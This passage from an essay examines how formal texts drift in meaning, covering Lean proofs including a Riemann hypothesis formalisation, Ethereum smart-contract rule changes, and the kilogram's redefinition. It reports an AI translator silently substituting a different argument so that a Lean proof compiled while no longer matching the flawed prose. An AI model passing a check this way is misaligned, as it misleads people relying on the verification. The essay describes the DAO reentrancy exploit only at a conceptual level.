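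∀s ∈ ℂ ((ζ(s) = 0 ∧ ¬∃n ∈ ℕ (s = −2(n + 1)) ∧ s ≠ 1) → Re(s) = 1/2)

That is, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

ℕ means the natural numbers, which start at 0 in Lean but at 1 for many mathematicians. A reader who starts at 1 would take the formula to exclude only −4, −6 and so on. That would leave −2 as a zero with a real part other than 1/2, making the hypothesis false. A printed formula could change meaning this way without anyone altering a character. In Lean, the formula comes with a definition of ℕ that fixes where the numbers start. The formula also requires s ≠ 1 because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return a value for every input.

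This line is Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis, which Alpöge did not write. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof.

The line is short only because it rests on other definitions. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, exported the statements of Alpöge's five main theorems, without their proofs but with everything the statements depend on. The export contains 51,692 declarations (definitions, axioms or theorems), about 3.5% of the 1,468,418 in the full proof. Probably not all of these are needed to understand the statements, because some are lemmas whose proofs nobody has to read for that purpose. Still, nobody could read all the declarations afresh for each new theorem. Readers trust most of them because other mathematicians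 have already used them.

The rest of the text could be replaced. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, also written with Claude, on 25 November. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Deleting unused code had saved only about 8%, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Sernau expanded the definitions until the proof was one long flat argument, simplified it, and packaged it again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The rewriting removed more than 99% of the lines and left the five theorems unchanged, but changing 1/2 to 1/3 in the statement would have produced a different and false conjecture.

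The Lean community certified the original proof within a day. It used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on 12 November, eight days before the proof appeared. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the answers:

1. Is the statement right? It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
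3. Does it prove that statement? The community put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. Is the proof valid? Several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

Computers answered the last three questions quickly. One kernel took under 28 minutes in Sutherland's run, and another took a little over three minutes. Only the first question concerns meaning, and the certificate relies on people's judgement to answer it.

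Each assumption added to a formal proof raises the question of whether it states the intended mathematics. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to a wider family of zeta functions. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an independent check confirmed that the extension compiles and uses exactly three declared outside axioms. Someone still had to verify that those axioms match the published theorems they stand for.

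### When the proof and the prose differ

Most mathematicians still write their proofs in prose, and AI systems increasingly translate that prose into Lean, a process usually called autoformalisation. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that people conclude too much when such a translation compiles.

Their simplest example is the cubic p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a proof with two errors. It factorises the cubic as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the cubic equals 1. It also claims that both factors are nonnegative, but x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct proof. Anyone told only that "the proof" had passed Lean would have thought the original argument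 was valid.

An AI system can depart from the prose argument and still meet its test of success. It revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem. If the prose argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different argument.

A more serious example comes from OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that solutions can "blow up", or break down in finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean version. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns an operator N, which takes the derivative of a function F in one fixed direction. The lemma limits how large N⁻¹F, the result of undoing that operation, can be. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m. The two versions are then:

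Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative of F. Both proofs break F into waves, each with a frequency k, and bounds on higher derivatives of F force the high-frequency waves to be smaller. The paper uses four extra derivatives. Undoing N loses one power of the frequency, which leaves terms no bigger than a multiple of (1 + |k|)⁻³, and these have a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a lemma that sums inverse fourth powers instead, so it needs a fifth extra derivative.

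Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch in a bound on the pressure, where the Lean version contains an additional quantity and is proved differently. They do not say that OpenAI's written argument is wrong. The extra derivative may not undermine the final result, since F in this lemma has derivatives of every order. The formal theorem stands because its Lean proof is complete, but it is unclear whether that proof verifies the paper.

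These mismatches were easy to locate once someone suspected them. When Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT that they were worried about Lemma 8.6, it took 3 minutes and 24 seconds to find the discrepancy and identify the lines responsible in both documents. But they had to know which lemma to ask about, and they describe checking by hand as delicate and very slow. Lean did not flag the mismatches because the Lean files contain no error.

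People also dispute whether the formal theorem answers the question they had in mind. De Moura says that outside checkers accepted the Navier–Stokes proof, while Superinteressante notes that mathematicians are still arguing over whether it settles the original problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the Navier–Stokes result as a "forced" version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. In Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a library of formal statements, a proof of any one of four statements counts as a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Formal encoding helps people notice that these are different claims, though they share one title in prose, but a kernel cannot determine which of them someone cared about.

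### The least member of an empty set

Some mistranslations arise because Lean functions must return a value for every input. For example, the function sInf returns the least member of a set of natural numbers, but it returns 0 if the set is empty.

Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook that defines n as the least natural number for which the equation x + y − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x and y. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. But the equation always has the solution x = n and y = 0, so neither n nor r exists. An AI that translates "the least number" as sInf gets n = 0 and r = 1. The identity becomes 4 = 4, which is true, so Lean accepts it even though the textbook's sentence was about a number that does not exist.

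In a statement of values, the same convention could do damage. Suppose a charter tells a fund to pay the least sum that will keep every orphan in the town fed. In a famine, no sum might be enough. A treasurer reading the prose would presumably spend everything the fund had. In code that uses sInf, the set of sufficient sums would be empty, so the function would return 0 and the fund would pay nothing, without any warning. An inspector could trace the failure to that function, whose documentation describes this behaviour, but only after someone had noticed that the orphans were not being fed.

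Bastounis and colleagues use definitions of this kind to prove that a perfectly reliable translator is impossible. They show that deciding whether such a definition picks out a number is even harder than the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in every case.

For a polynomial with whole-number coefficients in n and at least nine other unknowns, the textbook's definition makes sense if there is some n for which setting the polynomial to 0 leaves no solution in natural numbers. A hypothetical device that solves the halting problem could determine whether a solution exists for any particular n, because a program that tries every combination of the other unknowns stops exactly when it finds a solution. One could therefore test n = 0, then 1, then 2, and stop at the first n without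 a solution. But if every n has a solution, this search never ends, and one could never be sure from it that the definition fails.

A cleverer method cannot avoid this. The proof relies on a theorem of Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich, which turns the question of whether a program stops on a given input into the question of whether a polynomial equation has a solution. Anyone who could always tell whether the textbook's n exists could therefore tell, for any program, whether it runs forever on some input. Logicians already knew that even a device that solves the halting problem would not make this possible. Bastounis and colleagues add further layers of "for every" and "there is" to build definitions at every finite level of difficulty. This is the basis for their slogan that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

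The theorem is sound, but the slogan overstates the problem for translators. The theorem applies to a translator that must take every possible definition and either translate it or correctly declare it untranslatable. Human translators could not meet that standard either, unless people can do things that no program can. A less ambitious translator can often avoid the question by writing "if there is a least such n, and r = 1/(n + 1), then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". This preserves what the author said and makes the assumption that n exists explicit, without settling whether it is true. The charter's drafters could similarly add a clause for the case in which no sum is enough. The narrower practical lesson is that a translation that compiles may still have changed the meaning, and retrying until something compiles does not guard against this.

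### Twenty-six textbooks

Bastounis and colleagues also describe a large attempt to translate the meaning of mathematics into Lean, not just to obtain proofs. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had put 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing a library of 45,000 verified declarations and around 500,000 lines. Lean users quickly attacked the result on their discussion forum. Meta's paper claimed that 56% of the target statements in one book had Lean versions, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error and put the accurate share at 0%. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry, which Meta's website listed as about 60% done. He wrote that the successful part was exactly what Mathlib already contained.

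The critics judged particular books, so their verdicts don't give an error rate for the whole library. Still, Meta had described the code they judged as verified. It had also tried to check that the translations were faithful, but left most of that work to other AIs. As with Navier–Stokes, the code had no errors of the kind the kernel checks for.

Projects that formalise a short statement are much safer, because readers can easily check that the formal version means the same thing. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude formalised a proof of the theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and a schoolchild can check that the formal version matches. Readers have far more to compare when a project formalises a textbook or a reference work such as the Stacks Project, which covers algebraic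 geometry. Axiom Math has turned its roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

A statement of values is more like a textbook than like Fermat's Last Theorem, because it contains few proofs and many definitions and rules, any of which could be wrong by itself. McCarthy and Nugent also knew the subject and could still find the original books, in print or online, in a language they could read. A reader in four hundred years may lack these advantages, and if a formal charter outlives the prose it came from, nobody can compare the two.

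### Changed definitions and pinned versions

The faults in Meta's library and the mismatches in OpenAI's paper were there from the start, so they are mistranslations, not drift. The meaning of a Lean file can drift through the names it uses. When a file mentions the zeta function, Lean uses whatever definition Mathlib gives that name. If Mathlib's maintainers change the definition, every theorem that uses the name changes meaning, although its text stays the same.

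A statement in Lean can change while its name stays the same. In January 2026, in a collaborative project on prime numbers, Terence Tao corrected an inequality called prod_epsilon_ge after another participant spotted a mistake. He inserted a factor of 1/(1 + 1/89693), just below 1, and kept the name (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). The proof that relied on the inequality still worked because it had some slack. But anyone who cited prod_epsilon_ge with the previous week's version in mind would now be citing a slightly different claim.

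Lean makes repairs like this fairly safe because it rechecks every proof that depends on the altered statement. If Tao's new inequality had been too weak for a later proof, that proof would have failed at a specific line. Lean can also make outright mistakes easy to see. In the same discussion, an AI prover called Aristotle refuted another lemma as written, with the counterexample n = 9, M = 9, L = 2 and p = 2. Pietro Monticone asked whether the project should add the condition M < n. Few faults in a prose charter can be shown with such an exact counterexample and a likely fix. But Lean reports no error when a definition changes and all the later proofs still go through, whether or not the new definition matches what mathematicians mean by the word.

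Projects guard against this by pinning versions, which means recording the exact releases of Lean and Mathlib they use. Alpöge's proof is pinned to version 4.33.1 of both. Sutherland confirmed that its Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copy. With the version fixed, the name of the zeta function refers to one definition for as long as somebody keeps that copy. A prose charter has no real equivalent, since any dictionary stored with it would also be in prose.

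The drawback is that newer software may not be able to read the old text. The version of one independent checker supplied with Lean 4.36.0 could not read the core library of Lean 4.33 and stopped with an error about an unknown constant. A version of the same checker built for 4.33.1 accepted all 175,187 modules of the proof. Two other checkers supplied with 4.36.0 gave no verdict because the proof used a construction they did not support. These failures were abrupt but harmless and easy to trace, since each program stopped instead of giving a wrong verdict.

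A file that has to last for centuries will have to remain usable through far more than three releases. Sutherland's exported proof offers some protection, because it includes every definition it needs and several independent kernels can check it. The proof unpacks to about 62 gigabytes, and the file with only the five statements unpacks to about 350 megabytes. Future readers could check the proof without getting Lean 4.33.1 to run. They could write a new kernel from a description of the rules, if the description survived and they understood it.

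The alternative to pinning is to keep translating. Lean 4 cannot run files written for Lean 3, so volunteers converted all of Mathlib, finishing in 2023. Lean 4 then checked the converted proofs from scratch. This could not guarantee that each definition had kept its meaning, but a bad conversion of a widely used definition would very probably have broken some proof that relied on it. An error in a definition that few theorems used was much more likely to go unnoticed.

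Meaning in Lean can drift when someone changes the definition behind a name or the software that reads the file. Contrary to the first claim, drift does not collect in primitive predicates, because the library has none whose content comes from outside mathematics. The library's theorems also help keep its definitions from drifting, as the stored cases were meant to do for "harm". If someone changed the definition of the zeta function so that its value at −2 was no longer 0, a proof that it is 0 there would fail the next time anyone compiled it. Software could rerun a charter's stored cases in the same way, but a person would still have to specify which acts count as harm.

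## Ethereum contracts whose code stayed the same while its effects changed

Programmers can avoid words like "harm" if their rules deal only with things the computer system itself records. Ethereum is a network of thousands of computers, called nodes, that keep matching copies of one ledger. The ledger records who holds how much ether, the network's currency, and stores programs called smart contracts. When someone sends a contract a message, every node runs the contract's code on the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), a simulated computer with a published list of instructions, and updates its copy of the ledger. Once a contract is on the ledger, nobody can edit its code unless its programmers built in a way to replace it.

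### "Code is law"

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the phrase "code is law" famous in 1999, as a warning that software design controls what people can do online much as laws do. Many of Ethereum's early supporters turned it into the principle that a contract means whatever the machine does with it.

The strongest form of the argument is that a smart contract needs no one to interpret it. Somebody has to interpret a prose rule and then act on that interpretation, and drift can enter at either step. A contract that pays Bob 10 ether on 1 January involves neither step. "Ether", "balance" and "pay" need no glossary because they refer to entries in the ledger or operations on it. Nodes also check one another's results and reject any block of transactions that doesn't match their own calculation. If a website describes the contract differently, the website is wrong, just as calling a trivial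 theorem "RH" did not make it the Riemann hypothesis. A defender of this view can agree that programmers make mistakes and still hold that the contract's meaning is what its code does, whatever the programmers intended.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as an Ethereum contract. In the spring of 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million, from thousands of people who were to vote on which projects to finance. Its published terms gave the code priority over any explanation in prose. Members who disliked the fund's direction could split off, taking their share into a new "child" fund. The code for a split did three things, in this order:

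1. Work out the member's share from their recorded balance, and move that much ether to the child fund.
2. Pay the member any reward they are owed.
3. Set the member's recorded balance to zero.

A member could be another contract, and paying a contract runs its code. On 17 June 2016 an attacker's contract responded to the payment in step 2 by requesting another split. The recorded balance was not yet zero, so The DAO moved the same share again and made another payment, which triggered another request. With a share of 100 ether and twenty nested requests, the child fund would receive 2,000 ether before step 3 ran once. The attacker used this method to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

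People noticed within hours, because anyone could watch The DAO's balance fall on the public ledger. They could trace the theft to the order of the steps. If step 3 had come before step 2, the thief's recorded balance would have been zero by the second request.

Someone claiming to be the attacker soon published an open letter, arguing that the withdrawals were a legitimate use of a feature in the code and that the fund's own terms made the code decisive. This argument is hard to answer if code is law, because every node had run the contract correctly and agreed on the result.

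The DAO's rules locked the ether in the child fund for several weeks, which gave people time to debate a response. On 20 July most of the network adopted a hard fork, a change of rules that older software rejects. The new software contained a one-off exception that moved about 12 million ether from The DAO and its child funds into a refund contract. A minority refused to install it and kept using the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the stolen coins.

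The fork did not change The DAO's code, which remained at the same address on both chains. The chains shared a history up to one block and diverged after it. The code could not determine which history was right, since each was valid under the rules its own nodes ran. Both supporters and opponents of the fork appealed to what people had intended. Supporters said that investors had never meant to let anyone take the whole fund by repeatedly requesting withdrawals, while opponents said that people had joined Ethereum to make agreements that no vote could overturn.

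The flaw was a mistranslation, because the code allowed repeated withdrawals from its first day. The fork also did not settle when a network should override its contracts. *Gnosis Chain Warns of Validator Penalty* (Barbosa, 2025) describes a similar choice on Gnosis Chain, a separate network that also runs smart contracts. In December 2025, Gnosis Chain forked to recover about $9.4 million taken in an attack on the trading system Balancer. This time the network threatened to penalize operators who kept the old software. They could lose rewards or, in extreme cases, part of their deposit. One commentator asked whether the chain would now fork for every hack or only for losses above 5% of the money deposited, and why the threshold should be 5% rather than 3%.

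### An allowance of 2,300 gas

After The DAO, many programmers switched to making payments with `send` and `transfer`, two commands in Solidity, the main language for writing contracts. The protection these commands gave depended on how much gas EVM instructions cost. Each instruction costs a set amount of gas, which the person sending the transaction pays for in ether. If a call runs out of gas, it fails and the EVM undoes its effects. Both commands give the recipient's code only 2,300 gas. This was enough to log a payment, but changing a stored value cost at least 5,000, so a recipient could not use the payment to start a second withdrawal.

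The gas cost of each operation is part of the EVM, and Ethereum's developers can change it without touching any contract. In January 2019 they were about to activate an upgrade, Constantinople, that made some storage writes much cheaper. The auditing firm ChainSecurity found that after the upgrade, 2,300 gas would be enough for a repeated-withdrawal attack on contracts that had been safe. The developers postponed the upgrade. According to ChainSecurity's *Constantinople security update*, the firm and other researchers then searched the contracts already on the network for code vulnerable to this attack.

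Later that year the same allowance proved too small. Swende (2019) wrote an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, *EIP-1884*, to raise the cost of SLOAD, the instruction that reads a stored value, from 200 to 800 gas, and the cost of checking an account's balance from 400 to 700. Swende warned that contracts written for fixed gas costs "may cease to function". The change took effect in December 2019.

Dedaub's *Rising Gas Prices Are Threatening Our Security* identified contracts that would no longer be able to accept payments made with `send` or `transfer`. One of them, the contract for the NEXXO token sale, read three stored values before accepting ether: the sale's start date, its end date and whether it had stopped. Those reads used 600 gas under the old prices and 2,400 under the new ones, which exceeds the limit even before counting any other instruction. A KyberNetwork contract read only one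 stored value but also wrote a log entry, and Swende had said that combination might no longer fit within the limit.

Swende thought programmers should have known not to rely on fixed gas costs, because an earlier upgrade had already raised SLOAD from 50 to 200 gas and balance checks from 20 to 400. This seems a little harsh, since security advice at the time recommended `transfer` because it forwards so little gas. A participant in the forum thread *EIP 1884* objected that changing the EVM's rules breaks the immutability of contracts and should be a last resort. Dedaub's *Ethereum Foundation EIP-1884 bounty* accepts that the change would break "a decent number of contracts", but argues that the EVM has to be able to evolve.

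These failures are abrupt and quite easy to trace, because a payment to NEXXO either succeeds or runs out of gas, and a programmer can count the reads responsible. They are also evidence against the claim that formalisation only moves drift into primitive predicates. NEXXO's effects changed because the software that ran it had changed, and its code had no undefined word for later readers to reinterpret.

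### An instruction that stopped deleting

Changing an instruction's price can make a contract fail, but developers can also change what the instruction does. The SELFDESTRUCT instruction used to delete a contract's code and stored data and send its ether to a chosen address. *EIP-6780*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal that took effect in March 2024, removed the deletion in most cases. Developers made this change because a planned new ledger layout would scatter each account's data, leaving nodes unable to find and delete all of it.

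The instruction may soon change again. Ethereum Foundation's *Test SELFDESTRUCT Finalization*, part of the test suite for the next upgrade, covers a further proposal, EIP-8246. The three versions compare as follows:

| Rules in force | Contract created in an earlier transaction | Contract created in the same transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2024 | Sends its ether and deletes the contract | Sends its ether and deletes the contract |
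| EIP-6780 | Sends its ether and deletes nothing | Sends its ether and deletes the contract, destroying any ether left in it |
| With EIP-8246 | Sends its ether and deletes nothing | Clears code and data, but keeps any ether left in the account |

EIP-6780 lists two uses that it breaks. One is replacing a contract by destroying the old version and putting a new one at the same address. Some programmers had designed their contracts to be replaced this way, but now the old version stays where it is. In the forum thread *EIP-6780*, a participant objected that these programmers had never intended their contracts to be final, and that making them final could freeze people's assets.

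The other broken use is destroying ether on purpose. Suppose a contract from 2020 is written to destroy its coins by sending them to itself as it self-destructs. Before 2024, the coins disappeared. Now the contract remains in place and keeps them. The instruction still runs and the transaction still succeeds, with no error message. Anyone who checks the balance will find the coins and can trace the problem to that one instruction.

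*EIP-4760*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, would have made such a change more noticeable by steeply raising the price of SELFDESTRUCT over about four months before altering what it did. Many developers don't follow the proposals closely, but regular users of an affected contract would have noticed the higher cost. Ethereum adopted EIP-6780 instead, after the Ethereum Foundation commissioned Dedaub's *Removal of SELFDESTRUCT* (2023) to find out which projects each of two candidate changes would affect.

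### Telling people from programs

Until May 2025, Ethereum had two kinds of account. A person's account had a private key and no code, while a contract's account had code and no key. Programmers who wanted a contract to deal only with people commonly checked either that the caller's account had no code, or that `tx.origin`, the account that started the transaction, was the same as `msg.sender`, the account making the current call. The two accounts matched when a person called the contract directly but not when another contract called it, because contracts cannot start transactions.

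Ethereum Improvement Proposal 7702 (EIP-7702) lets people attach a contract's code to their own accounts, for example to make several payments in one step. The owner signs a message containing the network's number, the address of the code and a counter that prevents reuse. Nodes identify the owner's account from the signature. The account then runs the attached code when someone calls it, and the owner's key still works.

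The first test now classifies such a person as a contract. The second can now pass calls made by code, because a person's account can start a transaction and its attached code can then make a series of calls, with the two addresses matching every time. As the security company CertiK points out, a match no longer guarantees that the call is the first step in a transaction. A few contracts lost their protection against repeated withdrawals because they had relied on that guarantee, a practice CertiK calls rare and poor design.

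Some ordinary payments fail too. Before the change went live, a participant in the forum thread *EIP-7702* noticed that `transfer` would fail if the recipient had attached code with no function for receiving ether. A similar problem affects certain digital collectibles, whose standard transfer command checks whether the recipient has code and, if so, calls that code to confirm that it can accept the item.

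These tests are the contracts' closest equivalent to the predicate Person in the toy rule. The EVM has no instruction that detects people, so programmers tested for properties that happened to correlate with being a person. Armstrong's image classifier had the same weakness, because nothing in its training images separated "cat" from "black". EIP-7702 introduced a case where the correlation failed, as a white cat would for the classifier. The drift occurred in a stand-in for an undefined term, much as the first claim predicts, but it was caused by a change in the machine rather than in anyone's idea of a person.

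The tests still correctly report whether an account has code or whether two addresses match, so a contract may make the wrong decision about a person without giving any sign of it. Developers noticed the problem by reading the proposal and thinking about which assumptions it would break, and they could then look for the exact instructions involved. The behavior of those instructions may change again. EtherWorld's *Ethereum ACD Monitor #1* highlights EIP-7645, a proposal that developers have been discussing for a later upgrade, which would make `tx.origin` another name for the current caller. The second test would then compare an address with itself, so every contract would pass.

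### Fifteen thousand contracts in 2026

Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will raise many gas costs again. *Ethereum network upgrade could disrupt up to 15,000 smart contracts* (UA.News), citing CoinDesk, reports that creating a new storage slot would cost about 97,920 gas, up from 20,000, and that deploying a contract may cost 183,600 gas, up from about 32,000.

*Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) describes how Ethereum Foundation teams looked for problems in advance by replaying past transactions under the new prices and comparing the results. Most results were the same. Some transactions succeeded but used a different amount of gas, others needed a higher gas limit to succeed, and the rest failed even with a much higher limit. Contracts in the last group typically contain a fixed number, such as the 2,300 allowance, or choose what to do according to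 how much gas is left. The foundation also published a search page where anyone can enter a contract's address and see how it might fail and which price change is responsible, whereas people drafting a prose charter can't look up which clauses future changes in usage will break.

But replaying old transactions cannot test ones that nobody has sent yet, including an attack that only becomes affordable under the new prices. Outside auditors found more problems in the autumn. ChainSecurity reported 152, about half of which matched the Ethereum Foundation's own findings. Dedaub examined about 25,000 contracts with unusual gas use and found 70 issues of medium or high risk, 22 of them new to the foundation. Marius van der Wijden of the foundation estimated that the upgrade could disrupt up to 15,000 of roughly 90 million contracts, or about one in 6,000, with several hundred thousand dollars at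 risk. Earlier estimates had suggested fewer contracts would be affected.

The Ethereum Foundation had planned to activate the upgrade on Hoodi, a public test network, on 26 October. The developers postponed this because the new prices would break assumptions that existing contracts relied on. A month later they decided to keep the main price proposal unchanged. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that the developers have not set a date for the main network. Project teams are already fixing most of the serious bugs that the foundation found while contacting them. Broken contracts that nobody can update will stay broken, even if the search page shows exactly what caused the problem.

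### Freezing the machine

Leaving Ethereum's virtual machine unchanged would have prevented all these failures. NEXXO's three reads would use 150 gas under the 2015 fee schedule, SELFDESTRUCT would still delete contracts, and people's accounts would still have no code. Lean projects get much the same benefit by pinning versions.

The price of an operation in gas can stay fixed, however, while the work it covers grows. Nodes store the ledger as a branching tree, and as more accounts join, each lookup has to pass through more of it. Swende measured the time one widely used program spent on storage reads per 10,000 blocks. On Swende's scale, it fell from about 67 to 23 after the 2016 price rise but had reached about 150 by block 7 million. An attacker could therefore use up increasing amounts of every node's computing time for the same amount of gas.

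*Dodging a bullet* (Swende and Szilagyi, 2021) disclosed that this had been a severe threat to Ethereum until the Berlin upgrade of April 2021. ChainSecurity, which found the attack, calculated that it could make nodes spend up to 75 to 90 seconds on a single block, when new blocks were arriving about every 13 seconds. Berlin fixed this by raising gas costs again. The first read of a stored value in a transaction now costs 2,100 gas, almost all of the old 2,300 allowance. If Ethereum's rules had been frozen, the attack would still be possible, and a contract whose meaning never changes is little use on a stalled network.

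Freezing prices would also keep the network small. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026) explains that today's prices date from a much smaller chain, and that allowing more work per block without changing them would risk such attacks and unlimited growth in stored data. The new prices should allow about three times as much activity.

One compromise would be to run each contract on the version of the EVM it was written for. Every node would then have to maintain all the old versions, a complexity that EIP-6780 lists as something its design avoids. This would not stop the attacks either. Unlike a Lean proof pinned to an old version, which places no burden on others, an old contract would use today's shared computers at old gas prices, and attackers could choose the version with the lowest prices. Even Ethereum Classic, which exists because its founders refused to override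 a contract, adopted the EIP-1884 price increases in 2020.

Cryptography is another problem for a machine meant to last centuries. Ethereum treats a valid signature as proof that an account's owner approved a payment, which works only while nobody else can calculate the owner's private key. In November 2026, posts collected on the Ethereum Foundation's *Research & Development* page described AI as a more urgent threat to the secrecy of these keys than quantum computers, because AI models are starting to improve on decades-old algorithms. Some developers want replacement cryptography ready by 2027 instead of 2029. A frozen EVM would keep checking signatures the same way even after a valid signature was no longer evidence that the owner had approved the payment.

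## Standards fixed as quantities, from the kilogram to the twenty-dollar jury threshold

Ethereum's allowance of 2,300 gas stayed the same, but the work it covered changed. Drafters who distrust words might still prefer numbers, which were among the most stable terms in Card's study of the Constitution. The kilogram and the Bill of Rights' twenty-dollar jury threshold both began as quantities, but they have kept their meaning to very different degrees.

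### One cylinder and its copies

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps in a safe near Paris. BIPM's *Historical perspective* says that forty similar cylinders were made at about the same time, and that most went to member states after being calibrated against this prototype.

The kilogram was defined by a physical object, the prototype, so its definition needed no glossary entry of the kind that "harm" needs. The prototype also could not be wrong, because its mass was one kilogram by definition. If someone had chipped a corner off it, its mass would still have been exactly one kilogram, and everything else would have measured heavier in kilograms.

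But metal collects dirt from the air, so "the mass of the prototype" meant its mass after a prescribed cleaning and washing. *Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015) reports that washing removed 16.8 micrograms (millionths of a gram, µg) from the prototype when BIPM last cleaned it, in 2014.

The BIPM rarely compared the prototype with its official copies, doing so around 1889, 1948 and 1989. By the third comparison, the copies had become roughly 50 µg, or 50 parts per billion, heavier than the prototype. The difference was too small to notice in everyday trade, but physicists working at that precision could detect it.

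They could not say which object had changed, because a balance that compares two cylinders measures only the difference between them:

d = mass of copy − mass of prototype

If the difference in mass between a copy and the prototype grows by 50 µg in the copy's favor, the copy may have gained 50 µg, the prototype may have lost 50 µg, or both may have lost mass, with the prototype losing more. Weighing a third cylinder only adds another difference. The prototype was a natural suspect because a change in its mass alone would explain why the copies' masses had shifted in the same direction relative to it. The copies also shared an alloy, an age and a method of storage, so something could have affected all of them. If every cylinder had lost the same amount, no comparison would have revealed it, just as a community cannot notice when all its members change their usage together. Because the kilogram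 was defined as the prototype's mass, the copies had by definition gained mass. According to the caption of BIPM's photograph *the International Prototype of the Kilogram*, no one really knows why the masses diverged.

By the 2014 campaign, the official copies had changed by an average of only 1 µg relative to the prototype since the previous comparison, so the earlier trend had not continued. But BIPM's working standards, the cylinders it used for routine calibrations, had all become lighter, and the unit of mass it maintained with them was off by 35 µg. BIPM could detect and correct that error by checking against the prototype, but it had nothing comparable for checking the prototype itself.

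The 1889 conference could have defined the kilogram as the mass the cylinder had on the day of the vote. The cylinder's mass could then have drifted away from one kilogram, but nobody could have gone back to that day to weigh it. The original quantity would have stayed fixed but become impossible to recover, much like the original meaning of a constitutional phrase on Solum's account.

### Replacing the cylinder with a constant

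Since 20 May 2019, the kilogram has depended on the Planck constant, h, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. BIPM's official brochure on the units gives it an exact value:

h = 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m² s⁻¹

The International System of Units defines the second by a frequency of the caesium 133 atom, and the metre by the second and the speed of light. Once the metre and the second have fixed sizes, only one size of kilogram gives the Planck constant, h, its defined value. Physicists used to measure h using the kilogram, but they now take h as given and use it to measure mass.

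One instrument for this is the Kibble balance. An operator places an object of mass m on it and passes a current I through a coil in a magnetic field, until the force on the coil balances the object's weight. The operator then moves the coil through the same field at speed v and measures the voltage V that this produces. The strength of the field and the length of the wire affect both steps equally, so they cancel out:

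m = VI / (gv)

Here g is the local acceleration due to gravity. Physicists measure V and I against quantum effects that tie voltage and resistance to h and the charge of the electron. The charge cancels out too, leaving h, some frequencies and some whole numbers. A second method uses a nearly perfect sphere of silicon. Physicists use X-rays to measure the spacing between its atoms, which lets them work out how many atoms it contains and add up their masses, which they obtain from h.

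Redefining the kilogram with a poorly chosen value of h would have changed the measured mass of everything. In 2005 the two methods still disagreed by nearly one part in a million, or about 1,000 µg per kilogram. That was twenty times the divergence between the cylinders, and it was one of the main reasons for not redefining the kilogram then. The committee responsible for mass standards later required at least three independent experiments, using both methods, to agree with uncertainties below 50 parts per billion, and at least one to have an uncertainty below 20. BIPM's *Recommendation 1 of the 16th CCM* (2017) records that experiments had met the conditions on their number and methods. BIPM's member states then adopted a value of h that kept the new kilogram as close to the old one as anyone could measure. This was the reverse of interpretive drift, because the text of the definition changed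 completely while its practical meaning stayed the same.

Under the new definition, physicists still assume that h is the same everywhere and always, and that the formulas connecting it to the quantum effects are exact. They also need their experiments to agree, but at the finest level the results differ. Laboratories therefore use a consensus value, which BIPM calculates by averaging the last three international comparisons. Ten institutes took part in the latest one, according to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March 2026*. Since that date, anyone whose measurements trace back to the old cylinder has had to subtract 12 µg per kilogram. The consensus value has an uncertainty of 20 µg.

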